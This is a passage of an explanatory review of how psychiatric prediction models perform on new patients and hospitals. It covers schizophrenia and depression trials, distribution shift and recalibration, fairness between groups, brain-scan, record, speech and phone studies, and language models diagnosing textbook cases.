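- The patients may differ too much between trials, since "schizophrenia" covers people at very different stages of illness. Yet the models did little better between the most similar trials.
- The trials may not have collected the right data, or enough of it. They had no information about patients' social circumstances, which has predicted outcomes in other research on first episodes.
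- Outcomes may depend on the trial itself, such as how it recruited and treated patients. These things are the same for everyone in a trial, so a model fitted to one trial cannot learn their effects.

The third explanation would be bad news for ordinary clinics, because large companies ran these trials by similar methods, whereas clinics vary far more in which patients they see and how they treat them. As a modest way round the problem, Chekroud and colleagues suggest building a model within one large health service and testing it on that service's later patients. In PsychiatryOnline's *Many AI-Guided Psychosis Prediction Tools Not Much Better Than Chance* (2024), Chekroud compared small prediction studies to phase 1 drug trials, whose promising early results often don't hold up.

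### Replies to the schizophrenia result

Hieronymus, Hieronymus and colleagues (2024) blamed the method in *The path toward generalizable clinical prediction models*. When a dataset is small, adding predictors improves a model only up to a point, then makes it worse. The five trials together had 517 remissions for 217 predictors, or about 2.4 remissions per predictor. The trial of older adults had 24 remissions.

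Hieronymus and colleagues reproduced the effect with simulated data. They then used 18 placebo-controlled trials with 4,634 patients, cut the predictors to 33 and combined several kinds of model. Balanced accuracy averaged 64% in trials left out of training, and 67% in another 1,463 patients from trials that compared one active drug with another.

Their external score is higher than Chekroud's internal one, which is good evidence that 54% was not the limit. The reason for the improvement is less clear, because they changed the number of patients, the number of predictors and the type of model together. A balanced accuracy of 64% is still low. If sensitivity and specificity were equal, the model would misclassify more than a third of both the patients who improve and those who don't.

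*Ensuring generalizability and clinical utility in mental health care applications* (Coutts, Mena and colleagues, 2025) also reports models that worked on patients from a different trial. Two of the researchers had worked on the Chekroud study. They trained one model on a trial of 594 people with established schizophrenia and another on a European trial of 323 people in their first episode. Both models used 91 variables to predict remission at three months. The first had a balanced accuracy of 69% in cross-validation and 63.5% in the other trial. The second had 62.4% in cross-validation and 65.7% in the other trial.

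The results depended on the outcome being predicted. A model for a 25% reduction in symptoms failed its external test, and the percentage change in symptoms was barely predictable anywhere. The models relied heavily on how ill people were at the start, which helps predict remission because people with milder symptoms are more likely to fall below the fixed symptom level that defines it. Coutts and colleagues argue that initial severity cannot fully explain the models' performance, because the model from the established-schizophrenia trial did best among patients of middling severity, whose outcomes are hard to guess from severity alone.

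In *Generalizability of treatment outcome prediction*, models that used clinical data and brain connections to predict treatment outcome in depression generalized moderately well between an American and a Canadian antidepressant trial, which had 363 patients in all. Across these studies, models for treatment outcome sometimes do slightly better than chance on new patients.

### A depression model that held up

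*Generalizability of clinical prediction models in mental health* (Richter, Emden and colleagues, 2025) reports a much better result on an easier task, predicting how severe a person's depression was at the time of assessment. The study used data from 3,021 participants in ten research and clinical settings, nine in Germany and one spread across several countries.

They began with 366 inpatients in a research study in Münster and 76 clinical and personal variables. An elastic net predicted severity with a correlation of 0.57 in cross-validation. They then kept the five most useful variables:

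- neuroticism, a tendency towards negative emotions
- extraversion
- global functioning, a clinician's overall rating of how well the person is doing
- somatisation, meaning bodily complaints such as pain
- emotional abuse in childhood

The researchers fitted a new model to these five variables in the same 366 patients and tested it on nine other samples without refitting. The overall correlation was 0.60. It ranged from 0.73 among ordinary inpatients at the same Münster hospital to 0.48 in a general-population sample of 1,210 people who reported a past diagnosis of depression. That sample had only two of the five variables, so the researchers filled in the other three with the medians from the Münster patients.

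Richter and colleagues also report an overall accuracy of 80%, which they calculated from the correlation rather than measured. The formula, 50 + 50 × 0.60 = 80, is based on a hypothetical split of people into two equal groups. The correlation is easier to interpret. Its square is 0.36, so the predictions accounted for roughly 36% of the variation in severity.

Several things probably helped the model generalize. It had about 73 patients per variable (366 patients and five variables), compared with fewer than 10 for Chekroud and colleagues, even with all their trials pooled. The five variables come from standard questionnaires and ratings that different hospitals use in much the same way. The model also estimated patients' current state, whereas Chekroud and colleagues tried to predict a change four weeks ahead.

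Overlap between the inputs and the outcome also helped. Neuroticism questionnaires typically ask whether people often feel sad or worthless, and depression questionnaires ask about both. The rating of global functioning also reflects symptoms. Someone in a low mood may describe their personality, body and childhood more negatively, which would link all the self-reported answers. This is a milder version of the circular labels in studies that predict a questionnaire's total from its own items. It can make a correlation stable everywhere without making it informative.

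The researchers tested part of this objection by removing neuroticism and global functioning, and reported that the model still generalised well. That weakens the objection but does not remove it, because somatisation and remembered abuse are also self-reported. The results after treatment also support the objection. When the researchers used the original answers to predict severity after therapy in five samples, the correlation fell to 0.50 overall and to 0.20 at an outpatient clinic where treatment lasted almost two years on average.

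The study therefore shows that a simple model can give similar results in many places, but not that a model can diagnose depression, since every participant had the diagnosis or said they had once had it. The model's practical value is also doubtful, because a clinic can already measure how severe someone's depression is with the PHQ-9. Richter and colleagues say the model is not ready to support clinical decisions. They add that their participants were volunteers, so the study did not include patients in closed wards or those at risk of suicide.

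### What changes between hospitals

Statisticians call a difference between the training patients and the new ones a distribution shift. Some shifts are easy to correct for and others are not, so it helps to identify what has changed.

The simplest is a change in prevalence, the share of people who have the disorder. Suppose a model learned from a sample in which half the people were depressed, and a general practice uses it where one patient in ten is. If depressed people look the same to the model in both places, and so do the others, only the predicted risks are wrong. The correction uses odds, meaning the probability of having the disorder divided by the probability of not having it:

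new odds = old odds × (odds of the disorder in the new place ÷ odds in the training data)

A predicted risk of 80% is odds of 4 to 1. The odds of depression are 1 to 9 in the practice and 1 to 1 in the training data, so the corrected odds are 4 × 1/9 = 0.44, a risk of about 31%. The correction changes the scores but not their order, so the AUC stays the same.

*A causal viewpoint on prediction model performance under changes in case-mix* (2024) gives a simple way to tell whether a shift will damage calibration or AUC. In most diagnosis, the disorder causes the inputs, as when depression causes poor sleep. If only the prevalence changes, calibration gets worse but the AUC stays the same. In most forecasting, the inputs come first and help to cause the outcome, so a change in the mix of patients alters the AUC without harming calibration. Psychiatric models often use both kinds of input. Childhood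 abuse is a possible cause of depression and poor sleep is often an effect, so if a model uses both, a shift could worsen its calibration and its AUC.

The frequency of an outcome can differ greatly between groups of patients. In the trials that Coutts and colleagues used, 31% of patients with established schizophrenia were in remission at three months, compared with 68% of first-episode patients. When the researchers applied the model from the established group to the first-episode patients, its balanced accuracy fell by only 5.5 points, but it overestimated the risk of not reaching remission. The average gap between predicted and observed frequencies rose from 16 to 23 percentage points.

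A change in the kind of patient is harder to correct for than a change in prevalence. A model that learned to separate severely depressed people from healthy volunteers may rank people badly in a clinic full of mild depression, anxiety and grief. Correcting for prevalence cannot help, because the people without depression no longer resemble the volunteers. *External validation of clinical prediction models using big datasets from e-health records* (Riley, Ensor and colleagues, 2016) discusses a similar failure outside psychiatry. The Wells score, a checklist developed with hospital patients to help diagnose blood clots in the leg, does not work well enough in general practice.

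A model can also do worse at a new hospital because staff there record information differently, even if the patients are identical. One hospital may have trained interviewers who rate sleep on a scale, while at another a busy doctor ticks a box or forgets to. *Impact of predictor measurement heterogeneity across settings* reports that if the training data were more precise than the new data, the model ranks people less well and its predicted risks are too extreme, as if it had been overfitted. If the training data were less precise, ranking tends to improve at the new hospital, but the predicted risks are too close to the average.

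### What recalibration can repair

Recalibration adjusts a model's scores to a new place without changing how it weighs the inputs. For a penalised regression, researchers take the weighted sum z, which the model already calculates, and estimate two numbers, a and b, from local patients:

new risk = 1/(1 + e^−(a + bz))

Changing the intercept a raises or lowers everyone's predicted risk, which corrects for a different prevalence. A slope b below 1 pulls extreme predictions towards the middle, which corrects for overfitting or less precise measurements. As long as b is positive, patients keep the same ranking, so recalibration can bring predicted risks into line with observed rates but cannot raise the AUC. If the ranking is poor because the patients are different or the measurements are noisy, developers have to refit the model, collect better inputs or tell the clinic not to use it.

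Recalibration takes far fewer patients than building a new model because only two numbers need estimating. But those patients need trustworthy diagnoses. If researchers recalibrate to billing codes that miss half the depressed patients, the model will predict half the true risk. They must test the recalibrated model on other local patients, and they should also report how it performed before the adjustment, since a clinic without local data would have to use that version.

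Some errors are easier to fix in the input data than in the model's predictions. For example, if one hospital records unanswered questions as "no", it is better to correct those entries than to adjust every patient's predicted risk.

### Testing by group

A model can perform much worse in one group than its overall results suggest. Suppose a test includes 250 people with depression, 200 from a majority group and 50 from a minority. If the model flags 170 of the 200 and 30 of the 50, its sensitivity is 80% overall, but 85% in the majority group and 60% in the minority. Riley and colleagues recommend checking AUC and calibration in key groups, such as ethnic groups, as well as overall. Each group needs enough people with the disorder to give a precise estimate. With only 50, the 95% confidence interval around the 60% sensitivity runs from about 46% to 72%.

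Coutts and colleagues made such comparisons for their schizophrenia models. The table gives the balanced accuracy for predicting remission.

| Model and group | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|
| Established schizophrenia, men | 71.0% |
| Established schizophrenia, women | 63.3% |
| First episode, men | 66.1% |
| First episode, women | 61.8% |
| Established schizophrenia, white patients | 69.5% |
| Established schizophrenia, other patients | 66.7% |

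The gap between men and women was statistically significant in both models, even though sex was one of the inputs. In the established-schizophrenia trial, 71% of the patients were men, so the model had fewer women to learn from. The first-episode trial was more balanced, at 56% men, and still showed a gap, so the shortage of women may not fully explain it. Women may also respond better to treatment than the model expects. The gap between ethnic groups was not quite significant, and the researchers put Black, Asian and other patients in one group because there were too few to analyse separately. The first-episode trial was about 95% white, so it could not be used to compare ethnic groups.

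Other tests found smaller differences or none. Richter and colleagues found no significant link between the size of the model's errors and age or sex among 556 patients in their study. They did not report a comparison by ethnicity alongside these results.

For *Key language markers of depression on social media depend on race* (2024), Rai, Stade and colleagues collected Facebook posts and scores on the PHQ-9 depression questionnaire from 868 people in the United States. Half were Black and half white, with similar ages and the same balance of men and women. Earlier research had found that depressed people use "I", "me" and "my" more often. The study found this pattern in the white participants but not in the Black participants, who used these words more overall, whether or not they were depressed. Expressions of worthlessness and of being an outsider were also linked to depression only in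 the white participants.

The researchers then trained separate models on each group's posts to predict PHQ-9 scores from words, phrases and topics. The table gives the correlation between predicted and actual scores.

| Trained on | Tested on white users | Tested on Black users |
|---|---|---|
| White users' posts | 0.39 | 0.13 |
| Black users' posts | 0.20 | 0.13 |

With 434 people in each group, the difference between 0.39 and 0.13 is too large to be chance. Training on the group for which the model works poorly is the usual remedy, but it made no difference here. Rai and colleagues found the same pattern when they represented the posts with BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018.

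Wang (2024), in *Large language models for depression prediction*, questioned Rai and colleagues' results because the model trained on Black users did better on white users than on Black users. That is odd, but with samples of this size the difference between 0.20 and 0.13 could easily be chance. Wang's stronger criticism is that Rai and colleagues used BERT's representation of the text without training BERT further on the task, so a better model might find signs of depression that theirs missed. The tools are now old, and the study shows little about current language models.

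The cause is still unclear. Rai and colleagues suggest that depression may not show in Black people's language, or may show in features they did not measure, such as tone of voice. Rai also told Penn Today that the models might need more data from Black users, or that stigma might keep people from showing signs of depression on social media. *Do “Black individuals” really display no linguistic markers of depression?* (De Freitas, 2024) similarly argues that public posts are a poor place to look for distress that people would mention only in private. The correlation would also be weaker if the questionnaire measured depression less accurately in Black people, in which case the labels would be part of the problem. Whatever the cause, a clinic that used the model would serve its Black patients less well, and an average over all 868 people would have hidden this.

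### Why a model cannot be fair in every way

Researchers who find unequal results across patient groups often want every group to have the same sensitivity and specificity, and a predicted risk of 60% to mean a 60% chance of having the disorder in each group. If the disorder is more common in one group than in another, a model that makes mistakes generally cannot meet both goals.

Suppose 300 of the 1,000 people in group A have depression, and 150 of the 1,000 people in group B do. A model gives each person a risk of either 60% or 10%. In both groups, exactly 60% of the people given the higher risk have depression, and exactly 10% of those given the lower risk do. A clinic follows up everyone given a 60% risk.

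| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Given a 60% risk | 400, of whom 240 are depressed | 100, of whom 60 are depressed |
| Given a 10% risk | 600, of whom 60 are depressed | 900, of whom 90 are depressed |
| Sensitivity | 80% | 40% |
| Specificity | 77% | 95% |

Although the model is perfectly calibrated, the clinic misses 60% of the depressed people in group B and only 20% of those in group A. This happens because depression is less common in group B, so fewer people there reach the higher score, not because the model makes an error specific to that group.

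Now suppose the model had the same sensitivity and specificity in group B as in group A. It would flag 120 of the 150 depressed people and about 194 of the 850 others. Only 38% of the people it flagged would be depressed, so the 60% risk would be wrong for group B. The general rule connects the share of healthy people flagged (F) to the sensitivity (S), the prevalence (p) and the positive predictive value (v), which is the share of flagged people who have the disorder:

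F = S × p/(1 − p) × (1 − v)/v

If a disorder's prevalence differs between two groups but a model has the same sensitivity and positive predictive value in both, its false positive rate must differ between them, unless the positive predictive value is 1 and the false positive rate is therefore 0 in both.

The choice depends on what the clinic does with the score. A psychiatrist who reads it as a probability needs it to be calibrated for each group. For a screening programme in which a flag leads only to an interview, missing 90 of the 150 depressed people in group B may be the worse failure. A lower cut-off for everyone would find more of them but require more interviews. The prevalence figure may also be wrong. If clinicians overlook depression in group B, the true number could be well above 150, and a model that looks perfectly calibrated would underestimate depression in that group.

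## What external tests show for scans, records, speech and phones

Some of the largest tests on data from unseen hospitals have used brain scans, because groups around the world have spent years pooling them. The gap between internal and external scores is also easiest to measure for scans.

### Brain anatomy and depression

ENIGMA, an international consortium, asks its members to process their scans with the same software and then combines the results. *Multi-site benchmark classification of major depressive disorder using machine learning* (Belov, Erwin-Grabner and colleagues, 2024) used ENIGMA data on 2,288 people with major depression and 3,077 healthy people from 30 groups of participants. The 152 inputs came from structural MRI, which shows the brain's anatomy, and included the thickness and area of regions of the brain's outer layer and the volume of deeper structures.

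The team cross-validated eight models in two ways. In one, every fold contained people from every site. In the other, each site was kept within a single fold, so the test patients always came from sites absent from the training data.

Goya-Maldonado, Erwin-Grabner and colleagues (2025) repeated the comparison with 7,012 people and much finer measurements in *Classification of major depressive disorder using vertex-wise brain sulcal depth*. They used the thickness, curvature and depth of the folds at about 75,500 points on the brain's surface. They fitted a support vector machine and DenseNet, an image-recognition network already trained on ordinary photographs. The table gives balanced accuracy before and after ComBat, the correction for scanner differences.

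| Study and model | Sites mixed | Sites mixed, ComBat | New sites | New sites, ComBat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Belov and colleagues, best model with sites mixed | 63.9% | 52.5% | 51.3% | 51.5% |
| Goya-Maldonado and colleagues, support vector machine | 55.1% | 47.8% | 52.8% | 52.0% |
| Goya-Maldonado and colleagues, DenseNet | 57.8% | 56.1% | 51.2% | 50.8% |

At new sites, every model performed within three points of chance. ComBat can remove real differences between patients and healthy people, but that doesn't explain this result, because the models did just as badly without it.

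Belov and colleagues also worked out where the 64% came from. The share of participants with depression was 25% at the largest site and 61% at another, and four groups consisted entirely of patients. A model that can identify the scanner can therefore predict the diagnosis from the usual proportion of patients at that site. When the researchers dropped the sites without healthy people and used equal numbers of patients and healthy people from each of the others, the score with sites mixed fell from 61% to 53%.

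The score with sites mixed was even more misleading for patients on antidepressants. The best model separated them from healthy people with a balanced accuracy of 72%, but this fell to 56% at new sites, and to 48% there after ComBat. The models could not reliably identify any group of patients at new sites, even when men and women, early and late onset, or first and repeated episodes were analysed separately.

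### Four million models in one study

Belov and colleagues also trained and tested models within single sites, where differences between the thirty groups could not hide a real signal, as they might in the pooled data. At the larger sites, these models scored only 50% to 55%.

In 2024, Winter, Blanke and colleagues tested the same objection with far more kinds of data in *A Systematic Evaluation of Machine Learning-Based Biomarkers for Major Depressive Disorder*. One research project had recruited the participants, 856 people with current or past depression and 945 healthy people, in Münster and Marburg, Germany. The researchers trained and tested four million models on structural scans, functional scans, diffusion scans (which trace the brain's wiring) and a genetic risk score for depression.

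Average accuracy ranged from 48.1% to 62.0%, depending on the data and the method. Always answering "healthy" would have given 52.5%. Combining scan types did not help, and neither did grouping people by age, sex, treatment or whether they had recovered. Simulating perfectly reliable data brought no significant improvement. The findings held within each city, and the structural results held in a separate Münster study of 1,198 people.

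Scores this low more likely mean that the anatomical differences are tiny compared with the ordinary variation between people, or that they exist only in some patients with the diagnosis. Unreliable labels cannot fully explain the scores, because even with the poor agreement on depression in the DSM-5 field trials, a model that was never wrong would match a clinician's labels for about 76% of patients.

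### Brain anatomy and bipolar disorder

Structural scans have done a little better with bipolar disorder. For the 2018 study *Using structural MRI to identify bipolar disorders*, ENIGMA researchers trained support vector machines on scans from 853 patients and 2,167 healthy people in 13 groups. Within single sites, accuracy ranged from 45% to 81%, and the combined single-site results were no better than chance. Pooling the data from all sites gave 65.2%. Training on all but one site and testing on the one left out, for each site in turn, gave 58.7%, with a 95% interval from 56.7% to 60.6%.

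Always answering "healthy" would have been right for 72% of the participants, which is higher than both scores. The pooled model's AUC of 0.71 is better evidence that it had learned something, but a site effect could account for part of it. The model was right more often about people taking anticonvulsants, which doctors prescribe as mood stabilisers. It may have been detecting the drugs, or a more severe illness that led doctors to prescribe them.

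### Functional scans at new hospitals

Models that use functional MRI have done slightly better at new sites. Many are trained on REST-meta-MDD, a collection of scans from 25 research groups at 17 Chinese hospitals. In *M2LG-DG*, Hasan, Zhu and colleagues (2026) used scans of 1,212 people with depression and 1,057 healthy people from 22 of the collection's sites. They trained a network on 21 sites and tested it on the remaining one, and repeated this for four test sites chosen by size alone before they saw any results.

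The network is designed to avoid learning differences between scanners. Training adjusts its internal summaries of the scans so that those of depressed people from different hospitals become similar. It does not do this for depressed people from the same hospital, whose summaries may already be similar because their scans came from the same scanner. The network also uses each person's age, sex and years of education.

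| Held-out site | People | AUC | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Site 9 | 100 | 0.76 | 46% | 85% |
| Site 15 | 100 | 0.68 | 70% | 62% |
| Site 20 | 533 | 0.70 | 64% | 65% |
| Site 21 | 156 | 0.64 | 75% | 38% |

The method's average AUC was 0.695 and its average accuracy was 63.6%. The best of thirteen other methods had an AUC of 0.673, about 0.02 lower. Another reached almost the same score using only the scans, which suggests that personal data did not account for most of the performance.

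The network missed more than half of the depressed people at Site 9 and wrongly flagged 62% of the healthy people at Site 21 as depressed. A hospital that installed the tool would not know in advance which kind of error to expect.

Wang and colleagues tested their full system on four collections, leaving out one site at a time. The system corrects for age and head movement separately at each training hospital. The last column gives the AUC of the best competing method.

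| Collection | Disorder | Accuracy | AUC | Best rival's AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ABIDE | Autism | 64.8% | 0.657 | 0.638 |
| REST-meta-MDD | Depression | 64.5% | 0.662 | 0.632 |
| SRPBS | Depression | 87.3% | 0.924 | 0.906 |
| ABCD | ADHD | 66.1% | 0.753 | 0.728 |

The system outperformed every competing system on all four collections by two or three points of AUC, but AUC typically varied by more than that between held-out sites, by six to nine points.

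The same method was excellent at recognising depression in SRPBS, a Japanese collection, but mediocre in Chinese data, probably because the data differ in some way other than country. Wang and colleagues note that the SRPBS scans vary across acquisition batches. If a held-out batch came from a hospital that had also supplied training scans, the test would be easier than one on a new hospital. A difference in how the groups recruited patients and healthy people could also produce a high score. Some simpler methods also scored above 0.70 on SRPBS, but their results varied by 15 to 20 points from one held-out set to the next.

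### Why results on the same scans disagree

Other researchers have reported much higher scores on the same public collections. *Multimodal Connectome Fusion via Cross-Attention for Autism Spectrum Disorder Classification* (2026) reports an average accuracy of 82.0% over 17 autism sites, with one site left out at a time. Wang and colleagues reached 64.8% on autism, and Ubaida and colleagues reached a balanced accuracy of 63.2% with a leak-free pipeline.

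A better model could explain the 17-point gap, but a reader should first check what data the fusion model used in training. The model places participants in a graph that links people who resemble each other. If the graph included people from the held-out hospital during training, the model had already used their scans, though not their diagnoses. A clinic could not train a model on the scans of patients who have not arrived yet.

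Depression studies show a similar gap. *Neurocircuitry-Inspired Hierarchical Graph Causal Attention Networks for Explainable Depression Identification* (2025) also held out one REST-meta-MDD site at a time, and reports an accuracy of 73.3% and an AUC of 0.787 at the largest site, which had 479 people. Hasan and colleagues got 64.2% and 0.702 at their largest site, which is probably the same hospital with fewer exclusions. The nine-point difference in accuracy is too large to be chance with that many people. The exclusions could contribute to it, and so could using the held-out site to decide when to stop training.

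REST-meta-MDD also includes a site whose data duplicate another's, so a study that kept both would test its model on people from the training set. Hasan and colleagues removed the duplicate.

Averages can also mislead. *DBHiCo* (2026) reports an average accuracy of 69.8% across six ADHD-200 sites, against 67.9% for the best rival method. Everyone in its Pittsburgh data was healthy, and most of the methods it compared scored 100% there. If its own method did too, and each site counted equally, the average over the other five sites would be about 64%. A site's score is also external only if the method was trained without that site's data.

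*PsyDrift* (2026), which describes a system that scores how far a scan lies from those of healthy people, points out that AUC depends on how sites are combined. It calculates AUC separately at each of 20 autism sites and takes the plain average, so the smallest site counts as much as the largest. Pooling everyone's scores to calculate a single AUC also compares patients at one hospital with healthy people at another, so the result changes if all the scores at one hospital run high. The two figures are not interchangeable, and papers often report only one of them.

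Models can score well on external tests when the groups are easy to tell apart. *A multimodal large language model for evidence-based autism spectrum disorder screening* (2026) describes ASDchat, a language model that accepts other inputs as well as text. Its developers kept some of their 27 sites out of training and merged them into six test sites, because some single sites had only autistic children or only typically developing ones. The average AUC was 0.961, and accuracy averaged 84.4%, ranging from 78% to 90%. But the test compared autistic children with typically developing ones, whereas a child on an autism waiting list may have ADHD, a language disorder or anxiety.

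### Would more scans or pretrained models help?

Many researchers reasonably think that brain-scan models have had too little data. A scan contains thousands of measurements, a typical study has a few hundred patients, and weak patterns spread over many brain regions are hard to find in small samples. Scans of diagnosed patients are scarce, but scans without a diagnosis are plentiful. A network can first train on the undiagnosed scans by filling in hidden parts of them, and then need fewer diagnosed patients to learn a disorder. Similar pretraining greatly improved language models.

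The results for brain anatomy in depression do not fit the argument. Between the two ENIGMA studies, the sample grew by almost a third and the number of measurements per person grew more than a thousandfold. DenseNet had also been pretrained, although on photographs. Balanced accuracy at new sites still stayed between 51% and 53%.

In *Rhamba*, Pandey, Doodipala and colleagues (2026) tested pretraining on functional scans. They took their design from NeuroSTORM, a model pretrained on more than 28 million images from over 50,000 people. They trained networks to reconstruct hidden patches of the brain in scans of 1,041 people from the autism collection, then trained the networks further to recognise ADHD in the 973 participants of ADHD-200. They compared their networks with NeuroSTORM and with SwiFT, another network for functional scans.

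| Model | AUC, sites mixed | AUC, new sites |
|---|---|---|
| SwiFT | 0.69 | 0.45 |
| NeuroSTORM, three versions | 0.65 to 0.68 | 0.48 to 0.51 |

Their own networks did no better at new sites. Over 105 runs, they correctly classified an average of 93.1% of the training participants, 56.7% of the participants used to choose between versions of the network, and 47.5% of those at new sites. Always answering "healthy" would have been right for 63% of the whole collection. Accuracy had also dropped a lot in the original ADHD-200 competition at a centre that supplied no training data.

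An AUC below 0.5 suggests that the networks learned a pattern that was reversed at the new sites. That could happen if, say, one type of scanner was used more for patients at the training hospitals but more for healthy people at the new sites.

The experiment has two weaknesses as a test of pretraining. All the models in the comparison were pretrained on the same 1,041 people, so it shows little about what pretraining on 50,000 would add. The ADHD-200 scans also lined up badly with the standard brain template, with an average overlap score of 0.62, where 1 is perfect, compared with 0.94 in a schizophrenia collection from a more uniform source. The researchers kept the poorly aligned scans to imitate real conditions, but a network that learns what each brain region does will perform worse if the regions are in the wrong place.

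The schizophrenia collection has only 146 people, and each test used about 15 of them. SwiFT's AUC there ranged from 0.54 to 0.84 depending on which people were in the test.

There is therefore much less reason to collect more anatomical scans than more functional scans. Models using functional scans have identified depression at new hospitals somewhat better than chance, with AUCs of about 0.66 to 0.70 in data from roughly 2,300 people, and nobody yet knows how much a far larger sample would improve that. To test this convincingly, researchers would need to pretrain a model on scans from tens of thousands of people, freeze it, and compare its performance at new hospitals with that of a regression on age, sex and head movement.

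### Health records

Health records are cheaper than scans because clinics already have them. In the best-known recent test, *Predicting Diagnostic Progression to Schizophrenia or Bipolar Disorder via Machine Learning*, Hansen and colleagues (2025) tried to predict which psychiatric patients would receive a first diagnosis of either disorder within the next five years. Their model forecasts a future diagnosis, whereas the scan studies tried to detect a present disorder.

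One study used records of 24,449 patients aged 15 to 60 from the psychiatric services of the Central Denmark Region, and made a prediction before each of 398,922 outpatient visits. The inputs included earlier diagnoses, medication and the text of clinical notes, which was especially informative. The AUC was 0.70 in the training data and 0.64 at two hospital sites kept for the final test.

At a cut-off that flagged 4% of visits, the model's sensitivity was 9.3%, its specificity 96.3% and its positive predictive value 13.0%. Out of 1,000 visits, it would flag 40, and about five of those would come before a diagnosis of one of the two disorders. It would miss about 51 other visits that came before such a diagnosis.

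Separate models predicted schizophrenia better (AUC 0.80) than bipolar disorder (0.62). Performance dropped less at the new sites than it typically does for brain-scan models, but both sites belonged to the same health service and used the same record system. A hospital in another country would be a harder test, particularly for a model that relies on notes in Danish. Because the diagnoses come from records, a flagged patient whose bipolar disorder nobody recognised counts as a false positive.

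### Speech

Depressed people often speak more slowly and with less variation in pitch, so a short recording could in principle serve as a cheap screening test. Alghowinem and colleagues (2016), in *Cross-Cultural Depression Recognition from Vocal Biomarkers*, tested models on recordings of clinical interviews from Australia, the United States and Germany. The models were accurate when trained and tested on one country's recordings or on all three collections combined, but less accurate when trained on some collections and tested on another. Combining the collections makes the training data more varied, but the model is then tested only on recording set-ups it was trained on, so the result is weak evidence of how accurate it would be in a new clinic.

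A model trained on interview recordings may also learn from the interviewer's questions, as with DAIC-WOZ. Free speech avoids this problem. In *Evaluation of an AI-Based Voice Biomarker Tool to Detect Signals Consistent With Moderate to Severe Depression* (2025), Mazur and colleagues tested software from the American company Kintsugi on short samples of free speech from 4,456 people who were not in the training data. Its sensitivity was 71% and its specificity 74%. The reference standard was a PHQ-9 score of 10 or more, so the software was predicting the result of a short questionnaire. The test speakers came from the same recruitment effort as the training speakers, so this was a large internal test.

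Kintsugi planned to seek clearance for its screening tool from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), the US regulator of medical devices, but ran out of money before obtaining it. In 2026 the company announced that it was closing and would release most of its technology as open source. The FDA never ruled on the tool's accuracy, so the closure is not evidence that the software failed.

### Phones and wearables

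Phones and watches can record sleep, movement, location and screen use for months without anyone filling in a form. Xu and colleagues (2022), in *GLOBEM*, ran the first large test of whether models that detect depression from such data work on new people. They collected four datasets from more than 500 people at two institutions over two years, then rebuilt nine published depression models and added eight general methods for making models work on new data.

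Few of the methods did much better on a new dataset than always giving the most common answer. The researchers designed their own method, Reorder, which shuffles the days in a person's record and trains the network to put them back in order while it learns to detect depression. This pushes the network towards patterns in how behaviour changes over time. Reorder beat the other methods in most of the tests, but the researchers described its advantage as small.

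The same researchers later released a public collection covering 497 people and more than 700 person-years, so that others could test models across people and years. In their first tests, 18 methods again performed below the level they considered adequate. Habits differ greatly between people and change with the time of year. A student who stays in their room for a week may be depressed or may have exams.

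### The external tests side by side

The scores below use different measures, so they are best compared within each row. "Mixed" means the same sites supplied training and test patients.

| Input | Question asked | Internal score | External score | Study and year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brain anatomy, 152 measures | Depressed or healthy? | 64% balanced accuracy, mixed | 51% | Belov and colleagues, 2024 |
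| Brain anatomy, fine detail | Depressed or healthy? | 58% balanced accuracy, mixed | 51% | Goya-Maldonado and colleagues, 2025 |
| Brain anatomy | Bipolar or healthy? | 65% accuracy, mixed | 59% | *Using structural MRI to identify bipolar disorders*, 2018 |
| Several scan types and genes | Depressed or healthy? | 48% to 62% accuracy | Partly repeated in a second study | Winter and colleagues, 2024 |
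| Functional scans, pretrained networks | ADHD or healthy? | AUC 0.65 to 0.69, mixed | AUC 0.45 to 0.51 | Pandey and colleagues, 2026 |
| Functional scans and personal data | Depressed or healthy? | Not comparable | AUC 0.69 | Hasan and colleagues, 2026 |
| Functional scans | Autistic or not? | Not comparable | AUC 0.66 | Wang and colleagues, 2026 |
| Health records | Schizophrenia or bipolar diagnosis within five years? | AUC 0.70 | AUC 0.64 | Hansen and colleagues, 2025 |
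| Free speech | PHQ-9 score of 10 or more? | 71% sensitivity, 74% specificity | None | Mazur and colleagues, 2025 |
| Phones and wearables | Depressed or not? | Varies by method | Mostly close to always giving the commonest answer | Xu and colleagues, 2022 |

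## Testing language models as diagnosticians

The models in the last section learned from labelled patients, so researchers could measure how much accuracy each one lost at a new hospital. A language model can offer a diagnosis without having learned from any of the clinic's patients, so researchers usually can't measure that loss. Tests of language models can also go wrong in other ways.

A language model may have been trained on the test cases. Developers rarely publish the training text, so researchers who take cases from a textbook or a website cannot be sure whether the model is diagnosing the patient or repeating an answer from that text. Cross-validation cannot detect this kind of leakage.

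A language model's input is free text, which varies with who wrote it and what they left out. The model's answer also depends on how the researcher words the request. It can differ even when the researcher enters the same request twice, because most chatbots choose each word partly at random. A setting called temperature controls how random the choice is.

The developer can also change the model. A hospital's regression keeps its weights until someone refits it, but a chatbot company may put a new model under the same product name, and earlier test results then apply only to the old model. Because publication takes time, every study below tested models older than those in use in December 2026, and newer models tend to do better. On *PsychiatryBench*, a collection of 5,188 textbook questions, average scores rose by more than 10 percentage points across successive generations. The best models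 tested, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, scored about 84%.

### Textbook cases

Textbook cases are the easiest to obtain but the least like clinical practice, because an expert has already interviewed the patient, picked out the relevant facts and written them up so that a student can reach the diagnosis.

In *Simulated Reasoning and Self-Verification for Psychiatric Diagnosis in Generalist Large Language Models*, Sarma, Hanss and colleagues (2026) gave four models 106 cases from a DSM casebook and compared their diagnoses with the book's. GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash answered directly, while o3-pro and Gemini 2.5 Pro generated intermediate reasoning first. The researchers then added a check in which they showed the model its own diagnoses two at a time and asked whether the patient needed both. This check could remove diagnoses but not add them.

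The table gives sensitivity and positive predictive value for the models without the check. Both count diagnoses instead of patients, because one patient can have several.

| Model | Sensitivity | Positive predictive value | Wrong diagnoses the check removed | Correct diagnoses the check removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 77% | 53% | 54 | 3 |
| GPT-4.1 | 75% | 57% | 36 | 5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 79% | 63% | 19 | 6 |
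| o3-pro | 82% | 76% | 8 | 9 |

The models usually found the right diagnosis but added others. The book listed 163 diagnoses, and Gemini 2.5 Flash gave 257. The check helped the weaker models a great deal, but it removed more correct diagnoses than wrong ones from o3-pro's answers. Sarma reports past fees or other support from several organisations, including OpenAI, which makes o3-pro, and states that none had any role in the research.

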